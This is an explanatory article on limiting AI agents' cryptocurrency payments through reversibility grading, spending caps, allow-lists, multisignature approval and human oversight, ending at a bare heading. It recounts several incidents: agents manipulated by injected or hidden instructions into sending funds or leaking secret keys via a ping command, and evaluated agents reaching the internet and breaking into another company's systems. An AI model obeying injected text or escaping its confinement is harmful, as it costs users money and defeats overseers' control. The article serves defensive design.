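Suppose the pool holds 1,000,000 USDC and 1,000,000 units of a token that trades at $1 elsewhere, and charges a 0.3% fee. The agent misreads an instruction and spends $100,000 on the token. It receives only 90,661 tokens because such a large purchase pushes up the price, an effect called price impact. If it trades back before anyone else uses the pool, the price impact reverses. The agent recovers $99,455 and loses $545, ignoring network fees.

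But the pool is now paying more than $1 for the token, and automated traders will usually sell to it within seconds. Once they have brought the price back to $1, trading back yields about $82,900, a loss of $17,100. Selling in a much larger market could recover up to about $90,400 if the price holds. The same mistake with $1,000 loses about $8. The loss depends mainly on the size of the trade relative to the pool, so "token swap" can't have a single grade for all amounts.

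An agent can reverse a loan by repaying it, unless it loses the collateral first. If the collateral's price falls far enough, the lending contract lets other people buy it at a discount, and nobody knows in advance when that will happen.

Whether a contract deployment can be reversed depends mainly on whether the contract is fixed or upgradeable. The code of a fixed contract never changes, so a developer who discovers an error can only publish a new contract and ask users to move, unless the original includes an emergency function. An upgradeable contract usually has two parts. Users interact with a proxy, which holds the assets at a permanent address and runs code from a second contract. Whoever holds the upgrade key can point the proxy to a replacement for the second contract.

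An upgrade can stop further losses but cannot return money that has already left the contract. Whoever holds the upgrade key can also replace legitimate code with code that takes every deposit, so upgradeability makes a contract easier for its owner to repair but adds a risk for its users. If an agent has to deploy contracts, people should hold the upgrade key, because otherwise one compromised agent could endanger every user's assets.

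### Simulation before signing

Simulating a transaction can help show which rows of the table apply to it. The wallet, or a service it uses, runs the unsigned transaction on a copy of the ledger's latest state and lists what would change, including balances and approvals. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recommended such "dry runs" for online services generally, so that people could preview an agent's action before agreeing to it. On a ledger, a simulation can reveal that a call labelled "claim reward" would grant a stranger unlimited approval.

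However, the ledger may change between the simulation and the execution. In the swap above, the simulation shows 90,661 tokens, but if somebody else spends $50,000 in the same pool first, the agent receives only 82,601. The other buyer may be a trader exploiting the public waiting pool, which, as Alqithami notes, breaks none of the ledger's rules. The agent can protect itself by setting a minimum, such as 90,000 tokens. If the swap would deliver fewer, it fails and the agent loses only the network fee.

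A malicious contract can also detect signs of a simulation, such as an unusual block time, and do nothing harmful until the real transaction. The service that runs the simulation may be out of date or compromised.

Even a perfect simulation would not catch the payment on the wrong ledger, because that transaction succeeds. As fintechpov points out, a transaction can succeed without anyone having intended it. The blog suggests sending a tiny test payment and waiting for the recipient to confirm it through another channel before sending the rest. This is worthwhile for a large first payment to a new supplier but makes no sense for 400 purchases a day of $50 each. The test also shows only that the recipient can receive the money, so it would not expose a fraudster, who would confirm receipt too.

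### Teaching agents to avoid irreversible actions

Research on this problem is older than today's language-model agents. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) studied agents that learn by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. An agent crossing a room should walk around a vase, but one making an omelette must break eggs, so a ban on irreversible actions would be too strict. A simple penalty for irreversibility is also flawed, because it reaches its maximum with the first broken vase and is no higher for a hundred.

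Their alternative measures how many possibilities an action closes off. Let R(x; s) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, from 0 for impossible to 1 for already there. With c as the current state, b as the state if the agent had done nothing in its last step, and S as the set of all states, the loss of relative reachability is

d(c; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0), summing over all states s

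The agent's reward is then its ordinary reward minus a multiple of d. The simple penalty would be the same whether the purchasing agent paid $50 or $200,000. Relative reachability would penalise the larger payment far more, because an agent with an empty wallet can do much less. But the researchers tested the idea only in small grid worlds, and nobody can list all the states of a financial market.

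In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) had agents learn reversibility from experience. They defined an action's degree of reversibility as the probability of returning to the earlier state if the agent then acts in the way most likely to get back there. To estimate it, they trained a network to put shuffled pairs of observations back in chronological order. A dropped glass is always whole before it is broken, so the order is obvious, but a bouncing ball can pass through two positions in either order. If the network assigns a very high probability to one order, the change is probably irreversible.

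An agent can use this estimate as a penalty or as a filter that blocks irreversible actions. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) reports that with the filter, even an agent acting at random could balance a pole for the maximum 50,000 steps, while standard agents typically managed fewer than 3,000. The paper uses the penalty instead for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, because about half the levels require at least one irreversible move. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method's fixed time window, arguing that it hides cases where undoing an action takes many steps.

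Letting a purchasing agent learn from experience which actions can be undone would be risky. Honest suppliers return most mistaken payments, so the agent might conclude that payments are reversible. If it then paid a thief, the company would lose the money.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) has people write down the reversals in advance. A program then looks for a way to undo each proposed action, gives a sequence of actions the score of its lowest-scoring step, and blocks anything below 0.80. Effects outside the system score zero. In simulated customer-service work with six models and three kinds of task, the average completion score rose with the program in 8 of the 18 combinations. Stronger models often did worse with it, and the best model on airline tasks fell from 0.66 to 0.54. The completion scores do not measure how much harm the program prevented.

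On a ledger, the same rule would block every payment to an outsider, so it wouldn't work for an agent whose job is to pay people. An action with a low grade should normally get a smaller limit or a closer check, and be banned if the agent doesn't need it.

### Where software undo stops

Patil and colleagues also built GoEx, an early system that lets an agent act first and a person check the result afterwards, on the theory that results are easier to judge than code. For each action, GoEx finds a reverse action in a list or asks a language model to write one. It then records whether the reversal worked, so that the model can be "wrong at most once". That policy is reasonable for chat messages, but a single error can be enough to lose $200,000. Where no reversal exists, as with a sent email, GoEx restricts the agent's access instead.

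*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) takes a stricter approach with agents that repair cloud computing systems. It saves the state of the system, runs up to 20 commands and then uses alerts, broken service guarantees and lost capacity to measure how serious the remaining fault is. If the fault has become worse, it undoes the commands in reverse order. It refuses commands that it can't undo or replaces them, for instance by moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it. On two sets of test problems, its success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, classes this as benchmark evidence, unlike the results that other systems report from live use.

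Chen and colleagues prove that a completed or cancelled repair never leaves the system worse than it was at the start. The proof assumes that undoing restores the saved state exactly and that no other agent is changing the system at the same time. They acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult in practice when outside systems are involved.

Undo software writes old data back into storage. This is safe when its operator controls the storage and nobody else is changing it at the same time. A ledger payment to a supplier meets neither condition, because the supplier's key controls the supplier's balance and thousands of other people are using the ledger. Even where old data can be restored, doing so can destroy other people's work. In experiments by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a saved file removed the agent's edit along with a later edit by somebody else.

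*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own context, which its operator can always roll back, from the outside world, where rollback is only partly possible. Rolling back only the context can make matters worse. If a company restores its purchasing agent from a backup made before a payment, the agent has no record of that payment and may make it again, so it has to check the ledger before it resumes work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, calls rollback the rarest capability in such systems and finds that undoing outside effects such as payments is rarer still.

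Some software methods carry over to a ledger. In *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, miclchen proposes saving an agent's emails as drafts and moving the items it deletes to the trash until someone has reviewed them. On a ledger, an unsigned transaction is already such a draft.

### Choosing a payment system

The company can also improve a payment's grade by paying in a different way. If a supplier accepts cards, for example, the company can buy the same hour of computing time with a right to dispute the charge. (Tokens with a built-in dispute window would fall somewhere between cards and ordinary ledger payments.)

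A wider argument for keeping agents on conventional payment systems is that these systems could be used to shut an agent down. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on Bank Underground, where Bank of England staff publish their own views, Denton notes that an agent may run across several countries and cloud services, with no single off-switch. But most agents need money to act on any scale, and money mostly passes through a small number of banks, card networks and payment firms. These firms can already see and block transactions, as they do to enforce sanctions, so withdrawing an agent's access to them could work as a "kill switch".

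Denton lists five possible controls:

- compulsory registration of wallets that agents control
- tighter management of the software connections through which agents pay
- limits on the purpose, value or number of payments
- flagging and escalation of unusual activity
- powers, prepared in advance, to cut agents off in high-risk situations

Denton calls the agent's access to money reversible, meaning that the authorities could withdraw or restore it as the risks became clearer. Withdrawing access wouldn't by itself bring back a payment that the agent had already made. A bank that can close an account can often also ask for a transfer back, but an instant bank payment may be easy to block in advance and very hard to recover.

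Cryptocurrency is the obvious way around these controls. Denton replies that most meaningful economic activity still involves the regulated system, that agents need exchanges to convert between cryptocurrency and ordinary money, and that large intermediaries tend to emerge even in decentralised networks. This is persuasive for an agent that has to pay wages or rent, but less so for one that earns stablecoins and spends them on computing time, since it may never need to convert anything. Stablecoin issuers would still be a point of control, but only for agents that keep using their tokens.

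The case for ledgers is strongest for small payments. Suppose a card payment costs the seller 2.9% plus 30 cents. On a $50 purchase that comes to $1.75, or $700 a day for the purchasing agent's 400 payments, which sellers will try to recover through their prices. On a one-cent data request, the fee is more than 30 times the price. Some ledgers can process such a payment for a fraction of a cent, and no one would bother to dispute it anyway.

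At the error rate assumed earlier, the risk of an emptied wallet costs $2 per payment, so a card that removed this risk would just about justify its $1.75 fee. But if the company can limit losses from the wallet, it gets most of that protection for much less, and the ledger becomes cheaper than the card.

Ledgers also operate at night and at weekends, when some bank transfers have to wait, but this advantage has shrunk because cards and many instant bank payments now work around the clock too. For some users, it matters more that a ledger address takes seconds to create and requires no bank account. This helps a small data seller in a country with poor banking, and it helps software, which can't open a bank account in its own name. It matters little to a company that already has an account, and it worries anyone who wants to govern agents through banks.

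The company in the example could pay its large regular suppliers by card or bank transfer and give the agent a freezable stablecoin for small purchases. The agent would then need only one type of action from the table, or two if some sellers' contracts require approvals. It has no reason to borrow, vote, bridge tokens or deploy contracts, so the signer should refuse all four.

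## Limiting how much an agent can spend and where

An agent that can only make stablecoin payments can still send the whole balance to the wrong address. A spending limit caps that loss even if nobody notices the mistake in time, so it is more useful on a ledger than any control that depends on a quick reaction.

### The limits

The simplest limit is a separately funded wallet. A company keeps most of its money in an account whose key the agent cannot use, and moves into the agent's wallet only what it needs for a day or two. The agent can lose no more than the wallet contains plus whatever the company adds before somebody notices. A script that automatically refills the wallet weakens this limit, because it keeps adding money while a thief empties the wallet.

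Some trading platforms offer this separation as standard. The website Finder compared five platforms in an article carried by Boston 25 News. Robinhood gives an agent its own separately funded account. Coinbase gives it a sub-account in which the customer sets the total capital, the permitted assets and the maximum trade size. Webull connects the agent to the customer's main account, and its disclosures describe no separate one.

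A cap per transaction blocks single large payments. The purchasing agent's payments average $50, so a $500 cap would rarely block a legitimate payment and would catch most misplaced decimal points. Alone, it does little against a thief or a runaway program, which could empty the wallet with 400 payments of $500 in less than seven minutes, at one payment a second. The company therefore also needs a cap on total spending per period, such as a day.

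An allow-list names the addresses the agent may pay and the contract functions it may call. The functions matter because a call such as a token approval can give money away without being a payment. Marino and Juels mention AIxbt, an agent that sent an attacker $100,000 worth of ether after a command injection. A list of approved recipients would have blocked that transfer whatever the attacker had written. The purchasing agent is harder to restrict because it sometimes buys from small sellers it has never used before. The company could apply the normal caps to listed suppliers and limit spending on all other sellers to a combined $200 a day.

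A temporary key stops working at a set time, so a copy found after that in a log file or backup is useless. But an expiry date doesn't slow a thief who has the key while it still works. The spending cap should apply to the account, not to each key. If each key has its own $25,000 budget, a company that issues a new key before the old one expires in effect doubles its limit.

### Why limits belong outside the model

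Writing these limits into the agent's instructions is the easiest way to set them, but it isn't enough, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and security firms. The paper recommends treating the model as an operating system treats a program it has no reason to trust. The program can request anything, but a separate component, the reference monitor, checks each request against a written policy before anything happens. For the purchasing agent, the signer or the smart-contract account would be the monitor.

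Limits on an agent's spending work only if the monitor checks every request and the agent cannot change the policy or the monitor. A $500 cap does not constrain the agent if it has a second copy of the key or can edit the file that contains the cap. The agent should also have no more permissions than its task requires.

The paper argues against relying on training alone. Training can make models much harder to manipulate, but attackers have repeatedly found ways around such defences, and a model's behaviour can vary from run to run. Adding a second model to check the first doesn't solve this, because an attacker can prepare text that gets past both. A fixed rule can also be tightened predictably. If the company lowers the cap from $500 to $300, every payment the old cap blocked stays blocked.

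As evidence, the paper examines eleven real attacks on AI agents and identifies the security principles that each one violated. Because this analysis is retrospective, it doesn't measure how many attacks such a system would stop in practice. The paper also responds to the objection that capable agents will break out of whatever confines them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being evaluated without direct internet access reached the internet through a shared service for downloading software packages and broke into systems at the company Hugging Face. The paper attributes this to incomplete checking rather than a flaw in the general approach. That explanation is a little too convenient, because one can describe almost any escape afterwards as a gap in the checks.

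It is more convincing for payments because there are far fewer routes to close. Money can leave a smart-contract account only in ways that its program and the token contracts allow, whereas a computer connected to other services has many routes out. The policy is also easier to write. The paper describes rules such as "do not share sensitive data" as an unsolved problem, since software cannot easily tell what counts as sensitive. A program can check the amount, the recipient and the function exactly because they are all fields in a transaction, though it can't check whether the company needed the data it bought.

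### Prompt, custodian or account program

| | Instruction in the prompt | Custodian's policy software | Smart-contract account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies the limit | The model | The custodian's servers, before signing | The ledger's nodes, during execution |
| If an attacker manipulates the agent | The limit may fail | The limit holds | The limit holds |
| What the check can use | Anything the model reads | The transaction and company records, such as orders and invoices | The transaction and other data on the ledger |
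| Who can change the limit | Anyone who can influence the text | Administrators at the company or the custodian | Whoever holds the owner's key |
| Main weakness | No guarantee | Errors, break-ins and outages at the custodian | Errors in the program |

With a smart-contract account under ERC-4337, the agent signs a request called a user operation instead of sending an ordinary transaction. A service called a bundler puts the request into its own transaction and sends it to a shared contract, the EntryPoint. The EntryPoint first calls the company's account, whose program checks the agent's signature and whether the key has expired. If the request is valid, the EntryPoint calls the account again to carry out the payment. The program can check the recipient, function and amount, and add the payment to a running total. If a check fails, no payment goes out, although the account may still owe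 a fee. ERC-4337 standardises only this procedure and sets no spending cap, so the limits depend on the account program the company chooses.

With EIP-7702, the owner of an ordinary account can sign an authorisation that attaches spending-limit code to it. The code can then accept a separate, limited key for the agent. The original key can still bypass the limits, so if the agent's software already holds that key, adding the code does not restrict the agent, and the owner should move the money to a new account.

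A custodian can check things that a ledger program can't, such as whether a payment matches an open order, and it can add up spending on several ledgers. A sensible design puts the hard caps in the account program and the more detailed rules in the custodian's software. If the custodian then makes a mistake, the caps still limit how much can be lost.

### The purchasing agent's worst case

Without a cap, the purchasing agent can lose $200,000 with one signature. The company normally spends $20,000 a day, so suppose it sets a daily cap of $25,000.

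How the cap defines a day matters a lot. If the total resets at midnight, a thief can take $25,000 at 23:59 and another $25,000 at 00:01, which makes $50,000 in two minutes. A rolling cap avoids this by looking back over the previous 24 hours. It allows a payment of amount a at time t only if

a + (all payments made in the 24 hours before t) ≤ $25,000

At most $25,000 can then leave the wallet in any 24 hours. At the error rate assumed earlier, 1.46 emptied wallets a year, the expected annual loss falls from $292,000 to $36,500 if the company stops each incident within a day. A thief would usually take less, because genuine purchases count towards the same 24-hour total. After a normal day's spending of $20,000, a thief could take only $5,000 immediately, plus about $833 more each hour as older purchases drop out of the total.

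A spending cap slows a theft but doesn't stop it. If a thief gets in at 18:00 on Friday and nobody checks until 9:00 on Monday, the thief can take up to $75,000. If nobody intervenes for just over a week, the thief can take the full $200,000.

A rolling cap requires the program to store each recent payment, which incurs fees on a ledger. An allowance that refills steadily is cheaper because the program stores only the remaining allowance and the time of the last payment. With a maximum of $5,000 and a refill rate of $20,000 a day, the agent can spend at most $5,000 at once and $25,000 in any 24 hours. This allowance also protects better than a rolling cap against a sudden theft. Since the refill only just covers average spending, busy days would cause some delays, and the company might prefer a slightly higher rate.

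### Lobstar Wilde

On 20 February 2026, the programmer Nik Pash gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet containing $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana ledger, and told it to turn the money into $1 million, according to ForkLog. The agent also had a Twitter account. Strangers created a token in its name, LOBSTAR, arranged for the agent's wallet to receive the trading fees and gave it 5% of the supply. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR for people who begged it for money.

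On 22 February, a user asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus infection. The agent sent him 52.4 million LOBSTAR, its entire holding. COIN360 reported that observers blamed confusion between the units people read and the raw units stored on the ledger. On that theory, the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent a thousand times as many.

Pash, who blogs as pashpashpash, gives a different cause in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent's software had crashed because the name of a tool call exceeded 200 characters, and Pash had to start a new session. The software normally saves important facts before it shortens a long conversation, but the crash prevented this. The agent relearned its habit of tipping beggars from its old transcripts, but not that it already owned millions of tokens. It bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR, checked its balance, mistook the whole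 balance for what it had just bought, and sent it all.

Pash's explanation is more convincing because it accounts for the agent sending exactly its whole balance, which a misplaced decimal point would do only by coincidence. If he is right, the intended gift was about $300, not the $100 that Marino and Juels give or the $4 in the agent's own post. However, Pash benefited from the publicity. By his account, the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of that day, mostly from fees on trades of the token.

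The agent's post put the loss at a quarter of a million dollars, SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* at about $441,000 and Pash at $450,000. All three figures are market values (the number of tokens multiplied by a recent price), and the price was changing quickly. According to Edge & Node's *the 450000 lesson no one asked for*, the recipient sold almost immediately but got only around $40,000 because there were too few buyers.

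The swap formula from the previous section reconciles these figures. If a pool contains currency worth R, selling tokens with a market value of V brings in about V·R/(R + V), ignoring fees. Tokens worth $441,000 would fetch $40,000 from a pool with about $44,000 of currency. If the tokens were worth $250,000, the pool would need only slightly more, about $48,000. So $40,000 is the best estimate of what the agent could have got for the tokens that day, and the larger figures depend mostly on when someone checked the price.

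A cap of $500 per transaction would have stopped the transfer at any of these values, provided that it covered LOBSTAR and not just SOL. An allow-list of recipients would also have stopped it, but would have prevented the agent from tipping strangers. A temporary key would have made no difference. Funding the wallet separately didn't help either, because strangers had added far more to it than Pash had. A company can limit the risk from such deposits by having the signer refuse every token that isn't on a list, or by regularly moving unexpected deposits out of the agent's reach.

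According to Finder's article, Pash had told the agent to "make no mistakes". That is about as weak as a limit in a prompt can be. Finder also argues that trading platforms' safeguards would not have stopped Lobstar Wilde, because it wasn't a customer and its mistake happened before anyone could react. The second reason doesn't apply to a spending cap, which works without anyone reacting.

Owockibot, another agent with its own wallet, had what looks like a worse failure when its private keys leaked. No instruction to the agent could have stopped a thief who had the keys, but the loss was only about $2,100 because the wallet held so little.

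### What AP2 and x402 authorise

Two payment protocols standardize some of these limits. Google started the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and donated it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* describes version 0.2, which added support for purchases made while the user is away.

In AP2, the user signs a mandate, a digital document that sets out what the agent may buy. Ordinary code controls the screen where the user signs, so the model can't change what the user sees. A user who is present approves the exact purchase, while one who will be away signs an "open" mandate, which can restrict the price, total budget, merchants, dates and number of purchases. The agent later signs a "closed" mandate for a specific purchase, and the firms that handle the payment check it against the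 open one. In an example in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the user allows the agent to spend up to $200 with one merchant within one hour, and the agent spends $199.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to do the checking, as the systems-security paper recommends. Its protection against double spending is an exception, because it relies on the agent not to reuse an open mandate until it has received a rejection of the first attempt. A manipulated agent may break that rule, so someone else has to track both the mandate's use and the total budget. Farigate's *What your agent platform must present*, the documentation for one product that checks mandates, says the product records budgets and repeat limits but does not yet enforce them.

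x402 handles small payments for online services, and its name comes from the web's error code 402, "Payment Required". Dautner (2026), in *Visa, Stripe join AI protocol project*, reported that a foundation under the Linux Foundation now runs the protocol, which Coinbase originally developed. Version 2 appeared in December 2025. When an agent requests some data, the seller's server replies with a price. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request. A service called a facilitator then checks the signature and submits the payment to the ledger, without ever holding the money, as Cloudflare explains. Under the "exact" scheme, the agent authorises a fixed amount. Under "upto", it authorises a maximum and the seller charges for actual use. A cautious company should count the full maximum towards its daily cap, because a dishonest seller could overstate the use.

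x402 has no daily budget of its own, so the wallet or the custodian has to provide one. This can go wrong with a smart-contract account. For USDC, the agent signs a message that the facilitator submits directly to the token's contract, so the payment doesn't go through the account's own payment function. The account can confirm that the signature is valid, but it can't update its running total while doing so. A cap that counts only the account's own calls would therefore miss these payments. The company could have a custodian count them before signing, or give the agent a small separate wallet for x402.

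Neither protocol provides refunds. AP2's mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but the specification leaves dispute handling to others. If the agent paid by card, the card network's chargeback rules may help. Coinbase's *FAQ* calls "exact" and "upto" payments irreversible once executed. A seller can refund the buyer by sending a new transfer. The page mentions escrow only as a possible future addition.

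### How limits fail

An attacker can get around a $500 cap on each payment by making many payments of $499. A daily cap stops this only if one program counts all the payments. An account program can't count payments on other ledgers, so a company with accounts on three ledgers, each with a $25,000 daily cap, can lose $75,000 in a day.

Ten agents with a daily cap of $25,000 each can lose $250,000 in a day. They may well fail at the same time, since agents built on the same model can all be deceived by the same false web page. They should share one account with an overall cap, in addition to their individual caps.

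**A cap can be set in the wrong units.** Ledgers store whole numbers, so a token's contract counts in small fractions of the token. USDC has six decimal places, so a cap of $25,000 is 25,000,000,000 in the contract's units. Many other tokens have 18 decimal places. A developer who assumes 18 for USDC sets the cap a trillion times too high, and nobody notices because all normal payments go through. Even AP2's documentation is inconsistent about units, defining the maximum price as a whole number of cents but giving "100.50" as an example. The company should test every cap by attempting a payment just above it and checking that the payment fails.

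A dollar cap that covers several tokens needs a source of prices. If an attacker can lower a token's reported price, the agent can spend more of that token under the same cap. Prices can be uncertain even without an attack, as Lobstar Wilde's tokens show. Allowing only a single stablecoin and capping the number of tokens instead of their dollar value is much safer.

A cap on outgoing payments doesn't limit how much an agent can borrow. Suppose a company's wallet has $100,000 of assets deposited as collateral in a lending contract, and the agent borrows against them. If the contract then sells the collateral at a discount, the company loses money even though the agent has paid nobody. The signer has to block borrowing separately or limit the total debt.

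An allow-list for payments can leave a gap if it permits a function but doesn't restrict the values that the agent passes to it, such as the address that receives the tokens. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack that used a similar gap in Claude Code, a programming agent that needed a person's approval for many commands that could send data out. The command "ping", which checks whether another computer responds, was exempt. Instructions hidden in a file made the agent read secret keys and send them to the attacker by including them in the internet address that it pinged.

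**Contracts that become harmful.** A contract that was safe when the company added it to the list can also become dangerous later. Rekt's *Wasabi Protocol* describes an attack that took $5.9 million from Wasabi, a trading service on four ledgers. Virtuals Protocol had connected its platform to Wasabi so that more than 50 AI trading agents could open leveraged positions there. After the attack, Virtuals froze the margin deposits that relied on Wasabi and warned users not to sign anything connected with it. An address check would not have protected an agent that deposited money just before the attack, because the address was correct. The company can reduce this risk by checking who can upgrade a contract before listing it, limiting how much the agent may keep there, and making sure someone can remove the contract from the list at any hour.

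## Requiring human approval before a transaction is signed

A person can often catch purchases that fall within the agent's spending limit but that the company doesn't need. They can also approve legitimate payments that a fixed cap would block, such as a $3,000 annual licence for a dataset. Approval has to come before the wallet signs the transaction, because the company can't reliably stop the payment after that.

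### aixbt, an agent without an approver

aixbt is an AI agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets on X, formerly Twitter. On 18 March 2025 it sent a stranger 55.5 ETH, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* values at about $106,200. Accounts of the cause conflict. According to Protos' *'AI' crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*, the agent posted that it "got baited" into sending the money. Its maintainer, rxbt, replied that a hacker had broken into a secure dashboard and queued two malicious replies, and that nobody had tricked the agent.

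The maintainer was in a better position to know than the agent, whose posts misstated the loss as 30 ETH. But the maintainer had a product to defend, and The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) noted that no detailed technical explanation had appeared. Marino and Juels treat one early theory as settled when they call the incident a command injection.

On either account, a few messages were enough to move the money, and none of these reports mentions a person who had to confirm the transfer. If the maintainer is right, an approval button in the same dashboard would not have helped, because the hacker could have pressed it. The approver needs a key that neither the agent nor anyone who controls its software can use.

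A similar loss followed in May 2026. Somebody sent the chatbot Grok a public message in Morse code, and a payment bot called Bankrbot then transferred 3 billion DRB tokens to a stranger. The thief never used a private key, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*.

### How a multisignature wallet works

A multisignature wallet gives approvers keys of their own and moves assets only when a set number of keyholders sign. On Ethereum it is usually a smart-contract account, whose program stores the keyholders' addresses and the number of signatures it needs. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, describe the procedure in Safe, a widely used wallet of this kind:

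1. One keyholder proposes a transaction and signs it.
2. An online service stores the proposal and shows it to the other keyholders.
3. Each of them checks the proposal and either signs the same contents or does nothing.
4. Once there are enough signatures, anyone can send the transaction to the ledger, where the wallet's program checks the signatures and executes it.

Once the final approver signs, the payment is effectively sent. Anyone can carry out the last step, so the company has no further chance to object.

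The purchasing company could create three keys, give one to the agent and one to each of two employees, and require two signatures for every payment. The agent would propose and sign a payment, and either employee could complete it by signing too. The two employees could also move the money together if the agent broke down.

Alternatively, the agent can work without holding a key. *Agentic Asset Execution Layer for PRECOP* (2026) describes a design for issuing digital assets in batches, in which the agent can only propose a batch. A person approves the whole batch with one signature from their own wallet, and a signing program in protected hardware checks that signature before it uses the main key.

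If a wallet needs k signatures and software holds s of the keys, at least k − s people have to sign. Two agents that each have a key can therefore approve a transaction from a two-signature wallet without any person signing. One agent with a key can do the same if an employee stores another key on a computer that the agent can read.

### How many people should sign

Suppose each employee fails to notice a bad transaction 20% of the time, independently of the others, and the proposal goes to all of them. Write m for that 20%. If k of n employees must sign, the chance that a bad transaction gets through is

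P = Σ C(n, i) · m^i · (1 − m)^(n−i), summing over i from k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n.

| Employees who must sign | Chance that a bad transaction gets through | If one employee is away |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 20% | Payments stop |
| One of two | 36% | Payments continue |
| Two of two | 4% | Payments stop |
| Two of three | 10.4% | Payments continue |
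| Three of six | 9.9% | Payments continue |

The arrangement with three keys belongs in the "one of two" row because the agent signs its own proposals, so only one of the two human keyholders has to approve. Spare keyholders protect the company against illness and lost keys, but they make the arrangement worse than a single approver at stopping bad transactions. The wallet only counts signatures, so a refusal by one keyholder doesn't block the transaction if the other signs. The company can reduce this problem by having a custodian hold any transaction that one person has rejected.

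The assumption that approvers fail independently is optimistic. If every approver misses the same 5% of bad transactions, the chance that a bad transaction passes "two of two" approval rises from 4% to 8.8%. Requiring a third signature lowers it only to 5.8%, and no number of signers brings it below 5%. After the second or third signer, the company gains more from giving approvers separate sources of information than from adding people.

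### Which payments need approval

If an employee spends 30 seconds on each of the purchasing agent's 400 daily payments, approving them all takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. At $30 an hour, that costs $100 a day, five times what the ordinary errors cost. The agent also submits payments around the clock, so most would have to wait until an employee was at work.

Suppose 2% of the payments, eight in all, exceed $500. Together they make up at least $4,000, a fifth of the day's spending. Approving only these eight takes four minutes at 30 seconds each. The employee could instead spend five minutes on each, enough to find the order and check the supplier, and finish in 40 minutes.

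But splitting a payment gets around this threshold, as it does a cap per transaction. Fifty payments of $499 move $24,950 without review and stay just within the daily cap, and a lower threshold only makes a thief send more payments. The company should also add up unreviewed payments and require approval when, for example, one supplier has received $1,000 within 24 hours or unlisted sellers have reached their combined $200 limit. A thief using new addresses would then get $200 before a person had to approve anything. To get more without approval, the thief would have to control the addresses of listed suppliers.

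Some transactions need human approval even though they move no money. These include token approvals, changes to a supplier's address, increases to limits, and any change to the wallet's keyholders or program.

The company could instead approve a plan or a budget and leave the details to the agent. People already work with programming agents in roughly this way. Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. In a payment, however, the recipient's address is one of those details, and an error in it can lose the whole amount. Approving a plan works best when the signer also limits the recipients and the total.

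An agent can also ask for approval when it is unsure. This is useful but unreliable, because an agent can be wrong without being unsure. Lobstar Wilde, for example, had no doubts about its token balance when it gave away all its tokens.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Much of the recent data comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026 and examines the company's programming agent, Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to automatic approval of everything in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user interrupts.)

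Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That often works for code, which people can test before they release it. But an employee who interrupts a purchasing agent after a bad payment can't undo that payment and can only prevent later ones.

The study also used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, which is an upper bound because Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. Involvement was lower on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%).

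Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That figure is a poor guide to the risk of ledger payments, because nearly half the calls came from software engineering, whereas almost everything of consequence that the purchasing agent does is hard to reverse. Cryptocurrency trading for profit was one of the most autonomous groups of actions, scoring 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, though Anthropic could not tell whether those trades were real.

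Anthropic argues from these results that requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The 3 hours and 20 minutes above support that for small purchases. But the argument depends on people being able to intervene in time, which for a $200,000 transfer means before it is signed. Anthropic also sells agents, which are more convenient with fewer approvals.

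Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of requests, and warns of approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Careful reviewers would also accept 93% of requests if that many were harmless, so the figure does not prove fatigue. A company can test its own approvers by occasionally adding bad requests that the signer will refuse even if approved, and counting how many they approve.

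Older research gives better evidence that people check less when a machine is usually right, a tendency known as automation bias. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but imperfect. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out and followed its wrong advice even when instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the field and found the bias in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals. Training and instructions did not prevent it.

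None of these people were approving an AI agent's payments, but the conditions are similar. At the error rates assumed earlier, a person reviewing all 400 payments a day would see an ordinary wrong payment every two and a half days and one that empties the wallet about every 250 days.

### A second AI system as approver

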